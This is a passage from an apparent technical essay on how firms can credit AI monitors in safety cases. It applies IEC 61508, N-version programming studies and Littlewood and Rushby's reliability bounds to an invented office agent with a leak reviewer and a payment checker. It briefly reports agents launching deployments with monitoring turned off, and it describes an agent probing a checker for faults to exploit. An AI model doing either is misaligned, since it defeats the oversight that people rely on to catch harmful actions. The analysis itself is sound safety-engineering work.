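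These requirements apply to the assessor and don't make the components independent. If the same programmer wrote the agent and the monitor, the programmer's misunderstanding would affect both, even if an outside organisation assessed them. The firm needs separate developers to avoid shared mistakes, and a separate assessor to judge whether it has avoided them.

Assessments also have limits. In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, Lundteigen says one or two people typically spend a few days preparing, then one or two days on a visit, spot-checking the main documents and questioning the staff. Her sample checklist includes checking whether the design separates safety functions from other functions in both hardware and software, and whether redundant channels use independent cards, so that one broken card can't disable them all. An assessor with two days will probably notice a shared login on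 a permission list, but not a dependency missing from all the firm's records.

The quality of assessors may also vary. ZVEI reported in 2020 that the car industry had no established scheme for qualifying them and relied instead on their experience and reputation. An assessor of an AI monitor would need to understand both functional safety and trained models, and few people have much experience with both.

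The timing of assessments is another problem. The process industry's version of the standard requires an assessment before a plant starts up and then at regular intervals. Lundteigen gives five years as an example, and the supplier of the office's agent might release a dozen new models in that time. Eclipse S-CORE's rule is more suitable because it requires engineers to analyse the impact of each change and repeat the affected steps. Under this rule, engineers would recheck the agent's permissions for each new model but could reuse the existing evidence for the checker's code.

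The safety case must also specify who can switch the monitor off. According to Lundteigen, a safety specification has to cover overrides and bypasses, and how staff will clear them. Suppose the checker blocks the wages late on payday because of a mistyped account number. The office manager may be tempted to disable the checker, let the agent finish and turn the checker back on next week. The firm could instead let two people approve that one payment, keep the checker running for everything else, and log the exception where the agent can't change it.

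An AI company may train a model, build its monitor, test both and decide when to release them. IEC 61508 doesn't forbid this below SIL 4, and a sufficiently separate internal organisation might satisfy the standard even at SIL 4. But the monitoring team would need its own management and resources, and the team under pressure to release the model shouldn't be able to turn the monitor off. That restriction also has to cover software that acts on a team's behalf, since OpenAI's agents have launched new deployments with monitoring turned off.

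## Showing that the monitor does not fail on the same cases

A firm can give its email reviewer separate hardware, logins and developers and still find that the reviewer misses the same leaks as the agent. This can happen without either model interfering with the other, because some emails are hard to judge and both models get them wrong.

Suppose the agent leaks a secret in 3% of sensitive emails, and the reviewer misses 10% of leaks in tests. A safety case might well multiply these rates to estimate that 0.3% of sensitive emails leak a secret unnoticed. This estimate is valid only if the reviewer is as good at catching the agent's own leaks as the leaks in the tests.

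Software engineers had the same problem with N-version programming, in which several people separately write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Early supporters expected separately written programs to contain different mistakes, so two would rarely fail at once.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all used the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests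 wouldn't filter out shared mistakes.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each case required 241 results, and a version failed the case if any was wrong. Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%.

If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

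Their published tables include a particularly bad pair. Version 20, from Irvine, failed in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20 failed in every one of those 323 cases. Anyone using version 20 to check version 8 would have had a very reliable program that was wrong whenever it mattered. (The two may have given different wrong results, in which case comparing them would at least have revealed a disagreement.)

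Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. The program had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another failed 37 times. The first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. The specification didn't cause these mistakes. Experience didn't prevent shared mistakes either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several.

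### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual process with classroom programmers, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams each wrote the same program in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

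Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group should have counted failures on the same input, because these make a voting system fail whether or not the programs contain the same fault. In their own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent. They also argued that the UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six programs had little room to differ.

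In a replication, a NASA-led team ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, was part of that team. Another critic, Michael Lyu, ran a later experiment with Cai and Vouk. Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still calls fault correlation "a debatable topic".

Extra components can still help when their failures are related. Knight and Leveson reported that groups of three versions failed in about 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have been expected to fail in about 0.0001% of cases, more than 30 times less often. Knight and Leveson stressed that their result might not extend to other programs. It is good evidence against assuming independence, but an AI developer can't use it to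 estimate how strongly an agent's failures and its monitor's are related.

### Why separately built components fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) offers an explanation for why independently written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs. For any given input, some proportion of the people who might have written the program would have written a version that fails on it. This proportion measures how difficult the input is. If one version fails, the input was probably difficult, so another version is more likely than usual to fail on it too, even if its author worked in isolation.

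Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to components built by different methods, which suits an agent and its monitor better. The result takes four steps:

1. For each case, let *a* be the chance that an agent built in a certain way fails, and *m* the chance that a monitor built in another way misses that failure.
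2. Since different people built them separately, the chance that both fail in that particular case is *a* × *m*.
3. The overall chance that both fail is the average of *a* × *m* over all cases, counting common cases more heavily than rare ones.
4. The covariance of *a* and *m* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of *a* × *m* therefore equals the product of the averages plus the covariance.

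In symbols:

P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(monitor misses) + Cov(*a*, *m*)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the monitor, and negative if the monitor does best where the agent does worst. If the same process produces both components, *a* and *m* are equal and the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee therefore concluded that versions from a single process fail independently only in that unlikely situation.

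Suppose the accounts office's agent writes 1,000 sensitive emails, of which 900 are easy to judge and 100 are hard. The firm can choose between two reviewers. In tests with a leak planted in every email, each reviewer misses 10% of the leaks.

| | Easy emails | Hard emails | All emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of emails | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share in which the agent leaks a secret | 1% | 21% | 3% |
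| Leaks | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Reviewer A's miss rate | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Leaks that reviewer A misses | 0.45 | 11.55 | 12 |
| Reviewer B's miss rate | 11% | 1% | 10% |
| Leaks that reviewer B misses | 0.99 | 0.21 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the averages predicts three missed leaks for either reviewer. Reviewer A misses 12, because it tends to fail on the same emails as the agent. Adding its covariance of 0.009 to the product of 0.003 gives 0.012. Reviewer B misses only 1.2, because its covariance is −0.0018.

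A reviewer like B may be hard to find. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) accept that deliberately different methods could produce negative covariance, but they doubt that anyone could be certain of having achieved it for a particular pair of components.

Zero covariance is a more realistic aim for some simple monitors. The payment checker compares account numbers, and a persuasive invoice does not make that comparison harder. If *m* is the same in every case, the covariance is zero however much *a* varies. A simple monitor can therefore be easier to defend on this point as well as easier to verify. A developer can also avoid the question of covariance by arguing that such a monitor may contain no faults.

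Adding reviewers doesn't always help on hard cases. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of missing a certain kind of leak in an email. If they decide by majority vote, they would miss it about 65% of the time, according to Eckhardt and Lee's formula. If any one reviewer could block the email, they would miss it only about 22% of the time, but they would also block more harmless emails.

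### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes a revival of interest in N-version programming now that language models can write programs cheaply. Adding a second model to review the first is also cheap, but different models are trained on much of the same material, so they may fail on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. But larger and more accurate models had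 highly correlated errors even when they had different developers and architectures.

Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They devised a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, adjusting for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. This adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. They found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it.

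More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes, at least on the tasks in these two papers. This may be partly because good models answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining mistakes are mainly on questions that are hard for all models. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer keys, since two models that give the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

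The firm can't use the 60% as an estimate of its reviewer's miss rate, because both papers studied models from 2025 or earlier, and answering a test question is a different task from checking an email for leaks. The results are still a good reason for the firm to measure how often its own two models fail on the same cases.

### The miss rate on the agent's own failures

The firm can avoid assuming independence by measuring the reviewer's conditional miss rate, the share of the agent's leaks that the reviewer misses. Multiplying this rate by the chance that the agent leaks a secret in an email gives the exact chance that an email contains an unnoticed leak. In the example, reviewer A misses 12 of the agent's 30 leaks, so its conditional miss rate is 40%. Reviewer B's is 4%.

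Dividing the conditional rate by the average miss rate shows how closely the failures are related. The ratio would be 1 if the failures were independent. It is 4 for reviewer A and 0.4 for reviewer B. Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest the same ratio for two-part systems, expressed as the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence predicts. For versions 8 and 20 in the 1986 experiment, the ratio is more than 1,000.

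To measure the conditional rate, the firm needs a way to find leaks that doesn't depend on the reviewer. If the firm learns of leaks only when the reviewer flags them, the reviewer will appear to miss none. People could instead read a random sample of the agent's emails, including those the reviewer passed, and count how many of the leaks the reviewer had caught.

The conditional rate can also rise when the firm replaces the agent, even if the reviewer hasn't changed. Suppose a new agent never leaks anything in easy emails but is no better on the hard ones. It produces 21 leaks instead of 30, but reviewer A now misses 55% of them. The number of leaks that get through falls only from 12 to about 11.6. If the firm still used the old 40% in its safety case, it would predict 8.4.

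### Rare failures and deliberately chosen inputs

A good agent rarely fails, so the firm has few failures on which to test the reviewer. If the firm finds 30 leaks and the reviewer missed 12, the true conditional miss rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the firm would need the reviewer to catch about 300 leaks without missing any. If the agent leaks something once in 10,000 emails and sends 200 each working day, collecting 300 leaks would take about 60 years.

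Testers can provoke failures instead of waiting for them, for example by giving the agent confusing instructions or using a weaker model. But the leaks they provoke may be easier to spot than natural ones. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson, which found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that cause correlated failures. They suggest that test designers may make the same errors as programmers. If a language model writes the office's test emails, it may likewise leave out the kinds of leak that the agent and the reviewer both overlook.

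The results also depend on how likely each case is to come up. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call these probabilities the demand profile, and warn that a failure rate measured under one profile can't be used to predict the rate under another. The profile would change if the office took on a law firm whose emails were nearly all hard to judge.

A fraudster can change the profile deliberately. In the example, the agent and reviewer A fail together on 1.2% of all emails but on about 11.6% of the hard ones. If attempts were independent, a fraudster who could make the agent write only hard emails would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one leak past the reviewer in 20 attempts.

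Image classifiers share weaknesses of this kind, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that researchers have found universal examples that disrupt any of them. The average conditional miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform against a deliberate attacker. A better test is to have skilled people attack the agent and the reviewer together and to record how much effort their first success takes. Attacking each separately wouldn't show whether one message can defeat both.

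### How much confidence in independence is feasible

Bloomfield and Rushby say developers have no feasible way to validate that two components fail independently, nor any strong reason to believe it. In their example, two systems each fail on one demand in 10,000. If they failed independently, both would fail on the same demand once in 100 million. But to confirm that figure by testing, the developer would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure.

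Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that difficult cases become negligible as developers deal with more of them. In one San Francisco accident, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian beneath a Cruise self-driving taxi, which dragged the person several yards. They ask whether any test set would have included such an event. Two perception systems that had never encountered anything like it could easily both fail on it.

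They do think it is feasible to justify modest confidence in independence and to detect signs that it is absent. Detecting its absence takes much less evidence than establishing it. If reviewer A missed only 10% of the agent's leaks, the chance that it would miss 12 or more out of 30 would be less than one in 50,000. Twelve misses out of 30 would therefore be enough to reject independence in this example, but no result from 30 leaks could establish it with high confidence.

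Littlewood and Povyakalo calculate how often two components can be expected to fail together when an assessor is not certain that their failures are independent. Suppose each component fails on one demand in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% sure that their failures are no worse than independent. The cautious estimate of the combined failure rate is then about one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million that independence would give, because the remaining 10% of doubt must cover the possibility that the components always fail together. If the pair then handles 2,000 demands without a joint failure, the estimate improves to about one in 48,000.

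Reducing the doubt can help more than further testing. In another of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, one component fails on one demand in 10,000 and the other on one in 1,000. An assessor with 10% doubt would need to see 43,667 demands without a joint failure to support a combined rate of one in a million. With 1% doubt, 1,055 would be enough. Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest that evidence about how developers made the components different could justify less doubt. For two language models whose suppliers won't disclose their training data, it is hard to see what would justify 1%.

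McDermid and colleagues propose applying common-mode analysis to AI guardrails, which could provide some of this evidence. They suggest using model testing and red-teaming to identify "deviation classes", general ways in which models go wrong. Engineers would then work out what each class could mean in a particular setting. One class is distributional shift, in which a model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. This might happen in the accounts office if it took on a Danish client and both the agent and the reviewer read Danish poorly.

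McDermid and colleagues describe the idea as speculative and in need of research. Such an analysis can't estimate the covariance, and it will miss any class that nobody thinks of, but the firm can use it to decide where to measure. Testers could have the agent write several hundred emails in Danish, then find the leaks themselves and count how many the reviewer missed. If it missed half of them, the firm could have a clerk who reads Danish check the agent's Danish emails before they go out.

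## How much credit a monitor can earn, in numbers

If the accounts office's payment checker had no faults, it would never fail, and the firm wouldn't need to know which cases are hard for the agent. Nobody can be certain that a program has no faults, but the chance of a fault may be small if the program is very simple. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) use that chance to calculate an upper limit on how often the whole system fails. Their result lets a safety case give numerical credit for simplicity, which testing alone can't do.

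### What failure-free running is worth

If n hours without failure, with no other evidence, support only about even odds of another n hours without failure, the chance of lasting another 10n hours is about 9%. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies this kind of argument to the most demanding targets, but modest targets are hard to reach too.

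*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on assessing software, discusses the guidance in IEC 61508 on software that is "proven in use". To claim with 99% confidence that a program averages at least 100,000 hours between failures, a developer needs nearly 500,000 hours of failure-free operation. That failure rate only just qualifies for SIL 1, the standard's lowest safety integrity level. The program must not change during those hours, its inputs and surroundings must match the intended use, and the developer must have noticed every failure.

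If the supplier updates the agent's model every month, one office collects about 730 hours of operation between updates. A thousand offices could collect 730,000 hours in the same month, but their invoices and emails would differ from this office's.

Engineers can claim more if they have already examined the design. Using conservative Bayesian inference, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are justifiably 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after n hours without failure, another 10n are likely. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a starting belief about how likely each possible failure rate is, which few people can supply. The method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) requires much less from an expert and assumes the worst about the rest.

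Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the payment checker has no faults, and it then handles 10,000 realistic test orders correctly. The worst remaining possibility is a fault that affects about one order in 10,000, because a more common fault would probably have appeared in the test and a rarer one would do less harm. Even if any fault is that bad, the assessor can expect the checker to fail on only about one order in 500,000. Without the prior confidence, the same test would support a figure of about one in 10,000.

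Most of this gain comes from examining the design. A program with a 95% chance of having no faults has at least a 95% chance of running without failure for any length of time. The test limits how unreliable the program could be if it does have faults.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the tenfold gain to build a claim in stages. A product may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few copies are in use. Given the prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to support the first-year claim. A first year without failures then supports a longer claim for the second. The earliest users bear more risk, and each stage assumes that the future will resemble the past. The firm could try this with its payment checker but not with its agent, because nobody can justify the prior confidence in the agent.

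### A component that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and engineers might have been able to claim that its design had no faults.

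The theory assigns the complicated component a probability of failure on demand, *f*, which is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is called on. It assigns the simple component a probability of non-perfection, *q*, which is the chance that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail in its safety task. Other faults don't count, so a payment checker that prints the wrong date on its reports could still be perfect in this sense.

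The result takes four steps:

1. The system fails only if both components fail on the same occasion.
2. The simple component can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of system failure is therefore no greater than the chance that the complicated component fails and the simple one is imperfect.
3. The simple component was either perfect or imperfect before this occasion arose. For a known value of *f*, learning that it is imperfect doesn't change the chance that the complicated component fails now.
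4. The chance of both is therefore *f* multiplied by *q*.

In symbols:

P(system fails) ≤ *f* × *q*

The components' failures don't have to be independent, because step 2 allows for the worst possible dependence, in which an imperfect simple component fails every time the complicated one does. Multiplication is valid because *q* concerns a permanent property of the simple component, not its behaviour on a particular occasion. The assessor therefore doesn't have to estimate the covariance between the components' failures.

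Suppose 1,000 offices each commission a payment checker from equally good developers, and ten of the checkers have a fault. Each office's agent orders a bad payment once in 1,000 orders. The 990 sound checkers block every bad payment, but the ten faulty ones might let them all through. Averaged across all the offices, at most one order in 100,000 leads to a bad payment. That average doesn't describe any single office, which has either complete protection or possibly none and doesn't know which.

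Step 3 needs more care with an AI agent than with a reactor, whose primary system doesn't search for weaknesses in the secondary one. An agent might search the checker for faults and attempt a harmful payment only after finding one, or a fraudster might use the agent to do this. The checker's imperfection would then make the agent's failure more likely.

Suppose the agent normally does harm in one task in 10,000, but in one task in 100 if the checker has a fault the agent can exploit. The firm should then use one in 100 for *f*, which makes the limit 100 times weaker. The firm could estimate this rate by planting faults in a copy of the checker and measuring how often the agent, or a tester directing it, exploits them.

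### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

An assessor knows neither *f* nor *q* exactly, and beliefs about the two may be linked. For example, if the agent performs badly in tests, the assessor may suspect that the firm misunderstood the payment rule, and so trust the checker less.

Suppose the assessor thinks the firm is equally likely to have understood the rule well or badly. If it understood the rule well, *f* is one in 10,000 and *q* is one in 1,000. If it understood the rule badly, *f* is one in 100 and *q* is one in ten. Multiplying the average *f* by the average *q* gives about one in 3,900. The correct figure is the average of the two products, about one in 2,000.

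Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability, *C*, for mistakes that would defeat both components, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that the system always fails if there is such a mistake:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *f* × *q*

Here *f* and *q* are the assessor's average estimates if there is no such mistake. In one example, *C* is one in 100,000, *f* is one in 1,000 and *q* is one in 100, so the total is about two in 100,000. The value of *C* matches a recommended limit on claims about common causes in the UK's civil nuclear industry. If *f* and *q* both fell to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby accept that this may be a reason to distrust claims of extremely high reliability. It may also mean that their method is too crude for such claims, because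 *C* covers both real common causes and the links between an assessor's beliefs.

In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) instead have the assessor state a separate belief about each component. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that *f* is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that *q* is below one in 10,000, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

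The rule leaves open how bad things could be in the remaining 15%. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can matter more than the claims themselves. In one of its examples, an assessor is 95% confident that each component has a low failure probability, yet the cautious estimate of the system's failure probability is about 5%. This is because the doubts about the two components might coincide, and the system might then always fail. If the assessor can also be certain that the first component's failure probability is no worse than one in 1,000 and the second's no worse than one in ten, the estimate falls to about five in a million.

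Zhao and colleagues also address the difficulty of testing for perfection. A checker that has handled a million orders correctly may have no faults, or it may have a fault that affects one order in a billion, and testing can't distinguish the two. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes doesn't raise confidence that the checker is perfect.

They therefore define a component as quasi-perfect if its probability of failure is at most ε, a number so small that nobody expects a failure in the system's lifetime. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in 50 years, so an ε of one in 10,000 would give it about a 99% chance of never failing. If *q* is now the chance that the simple component isn't quasi-perfect, the limit becomes:

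P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − *q*) + *f* × *q*

Testing can reduce this *q*, but only if the number of tests is large compared with 1/ε. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, where ε is one in a million, 100,000 successful tests lower the upper limit on *q* only from 78% to 74%, and ten million lower it to about 0.014%.

The new term isn't multiplied by *f*, because a quasi-perfect monitor's rare failures might all occur when the agent fails. So ε has to be smaller than the target for the whole system. Showing this by testing is more practical for a payment checker than for most components. If the checker can process 10,000 test orders a second, it can process 100 million in under three hours. Testers would still need realistic orders and a reliable way to determine the right answer for each.

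### Continuous monitoring and unnecessary intervention

A reactor's protection system acts only on a demand, whereas many monitors watch equipment that runs continuously. For these monitors, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the monitored system's failure rate by the monitor's probability of non-perfection, then add the rate of failures caused by anything the system and monitor share, such as a sensor. They think designers can make this added rate very small, particularly if the monitor checks a property taken directly from the safety case rather than the detailed software requirements. A probability of non-perfection of one in 1,000 would then greatly reduce the risk.

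The monitor also adds the risk of intervening when nothing is wrong. The monitored system's low failure rate doesn't reduce this risk, because the monitor alone causes it. If an unnecessary intervention would be dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance of the monitor having any fault that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million. A chance of around one in 1,000 may be enough if tests support a low rate of unnecessary interventions even for a faulty monitor.

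The firm has to weigh both kinds of error by their cost. Suppose a bad payment costs £20,000 and an unnecessary block costs £50 in staff time and late fees. If the agent makes a bad payment in one task in 10,000, the expected loss without a monitor is £2 per task. A monitor that stopped every bad payment but blocked 5% of harmless tasks would cost about £2.50 per task, so the firm would be better off without it.

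A monitor can intervene wrongly even if its software has no faults. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when several of their displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset after receiving readings of the aircraft rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. Its designers considered such readings implausible, so the monitor was specified to treat them as evidence of a failed data connection. It followed that specification, but the readings were correct.

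Measures against false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this rule was meant to avoid false alarms. They would have had the monitor check how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier.

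Both cases show why a rule's quality can't be part of the monitor's probability of perfection. A rule may identify danger well in some situations and badly in others, so its quality has to be measured as a success rate over many situations.

### An invented example with a simple monitor

Suppose the office's agent takes a harmful action in one of every 10,000 tasks, and the firm will accept one in ten million. These figures are invented. Assume for now that every harmful action is a payment to an unlisted account, and that the agent and the monitor share nothing that could defeat both. The monitor then needs a probability of non-perfection of one in 1,000:

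1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The firm can't directly show that the chance of its checker having a fault is as low as one in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 3,000 checkers from comparable developers, all without faults. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 21 of the 27 programs failed at least once, so at least 78% had faults. Those programs were written by students and were more complicated than a payment checker, but the result suggests that ordinary care wouldn't be enough to reach one in 1,000.

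Assessors therefore have to judge the figure from how the developer built and checked the program. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible for a simple, thoroughly verified component. But they say they have little idea what values assessors would give in practice, because nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

To support one in 1,000, the firm would want at least a precise statement of the payment rule and a machine-checked proof that the program follows it. The proof should cover the code that reads account numbers as well as the code that compares them. An assessor would also need to consider whether the proof tool could be wrong, and to see extensive tests without a failure. If the final assessment found a single fault, the claim of perfection would be false, and Littlewood and Rushby would have the developer replace the whole component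 rather than repair it.

The firm also needs evidence for the agent's figure. About 30,000 representative tasks without a harmful action would give 95% confidence that the agent's rate of harmful actions is below one in 10,000, and the firm would have to repeat the test for each new model. Bloomfield and Rushby's pure approach gives the AI no credit, so *f* is 1. The monitor's probability of non-perfection would then have to be one in ten million, far lower than any figure Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. A firm that relies on multiplying the two probabilities therefore takes some credit for the agent's good behaviour.

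The estimate also depends on how confident the firm is in the two figures. Suppose it is 95% confident in each, and certain that *f* is no worse than one in 1,000 and *q* no worse than one in ten. If the two figures are always wrong together, there is a 5% chance that both are wrong, in which case the system could fail as often as once in 10,000 tasks. The cautious estimate is then about one failure in 200,000 tasks, which is 50 times the target.

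A fault in the specification has a more direct effect. Suppose 1% of the agent's harmful payments go to fraudsters' accounts that a clerk has mistakenly added to the approved list. Even a perfect checker would allow these payments, so one task in a million would result in a harmful payment, ten times the target rate. No proof about the program would reduce that rate. To meet the target, the rule can miss at most one harmful payment in 1,000, even if the program is certain to be perfect. If the rule misses one in 2,000, the program's probability of non-perfection can be at most about one in 2,000.

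The chance that a shared cause makes the system and the checker fail together counts against the same allowance. If the firm had to assume that this chance was one in 100,000, as in Littlewood and Rushby's example, it would miss its target by a factor of 100 however good the checker was.

### The same agent with a learned classifier

Suppose the firm uses a trained classifier instead. It misses 5% of harmful actions on a general set of test cases, but 30% of the harmful actions this agent takes. The safety case should use the 30% figure, because that is the classifier's conditional miss rate.

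| Monitor | Harmful actions that get through | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1,000 times too many |
| Classifier, using its average miss rate of 5% | 1 in 200,000 tasks | 50 times too many |
| Classifier, using its 30% miss rate for this agent | About 1 in 33,000 tasks | 300 times too many |
| Simple monitor with a probability of non-perfection of 1 in 1,000 | At most 1 in 10 million tasks | Meets the target |

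The classifier makes the system just over three times safer. A safety case that used the average miss rate would put the figure at 20 times, and so underestimate the harm by a factor of six.

The firm can't improve the figure by claiming that the classifier may be perfect. The classifier is known to miss harmful actions, so its probability of non-perfection is 1 and it earns no credit under Littlewood and Rushby's result. Its miss rate is also far too high for it to count as quasi-perfect. If the firm retrained it on the cases it missed, the firm would have no more reason than before to think the new classifier had no faults. Even if the new classifier passed every test, nobody could inspect it and explain why it would never miss a harmful action.

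The classifier can still earn credit for its measured performance. If people found 100 harmful actions by this agent and the classifier had missed 30 of them, its true miss rate would plausibly be between about 21% and 40%. A cautious firm could assume a 40% miss rate and claim that the classifier makes the system 2.5 times safer.

The simple monitor meets the target only because every harmful action in the example is a payment to an unlisted account. If four-fifths of the harmful actions were emails, which the payment checker does not examine, the firm would miss the target by a factor of about 240 even with both monitors, assuming the classifier misses 30% of each kind.

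### From probabilities to integrity levels

If these results were converted into integrity levels using IEC 61508's bands for the average probability of failure on demand, the simple monitor's one in 1,000 would be on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The classifier's 5% would fall within SIL 1, but its 30% for this agent would be too high for any level.

The conversion isn't valid. As with Anthropic's error rates, the bands apply only to random hardware failures. A one in 1,000 chance that a monitor has a fault is also different from a failure rate of one in every 1,000 demands. IEC 61508 uses these bands only for safety functions needed no more than about once a year. If the office's agent carries out 200 tasks each working day, it will take about five harmful actions a year, so the standard's hourly failure rates would apply instead.

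The standards don't solve this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the software of a SIL 4 system, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. The paper quotes another standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, because the available methods didn't produce trustworthy results.

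Rushby argues that a higher aviation level means a lower probability of non-perfection, but nobody has established what that probability is for each level. A developer who has done the work for Level A therefore still has to argue separately for a figure such as one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that their result could help to justify aviation's pairing of a Level A monitor with a Level C function. Both components contribute to the product, which is a reason to require some evidence about the function. The result fits the car industry's D and QM split less well, because that split is closer to setting *f* to 1.

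The calculation can also show when a higher integrity level for the monitor would be a poor use of money. If the payment rule misses 1% of harmful payments and the checker's probability of non-perfection is one in 1,000, making the checker perfect would reduce the estimated harm by only about 9%. Halving the number of harmful payments the rule misses would reduce it by about 45%.
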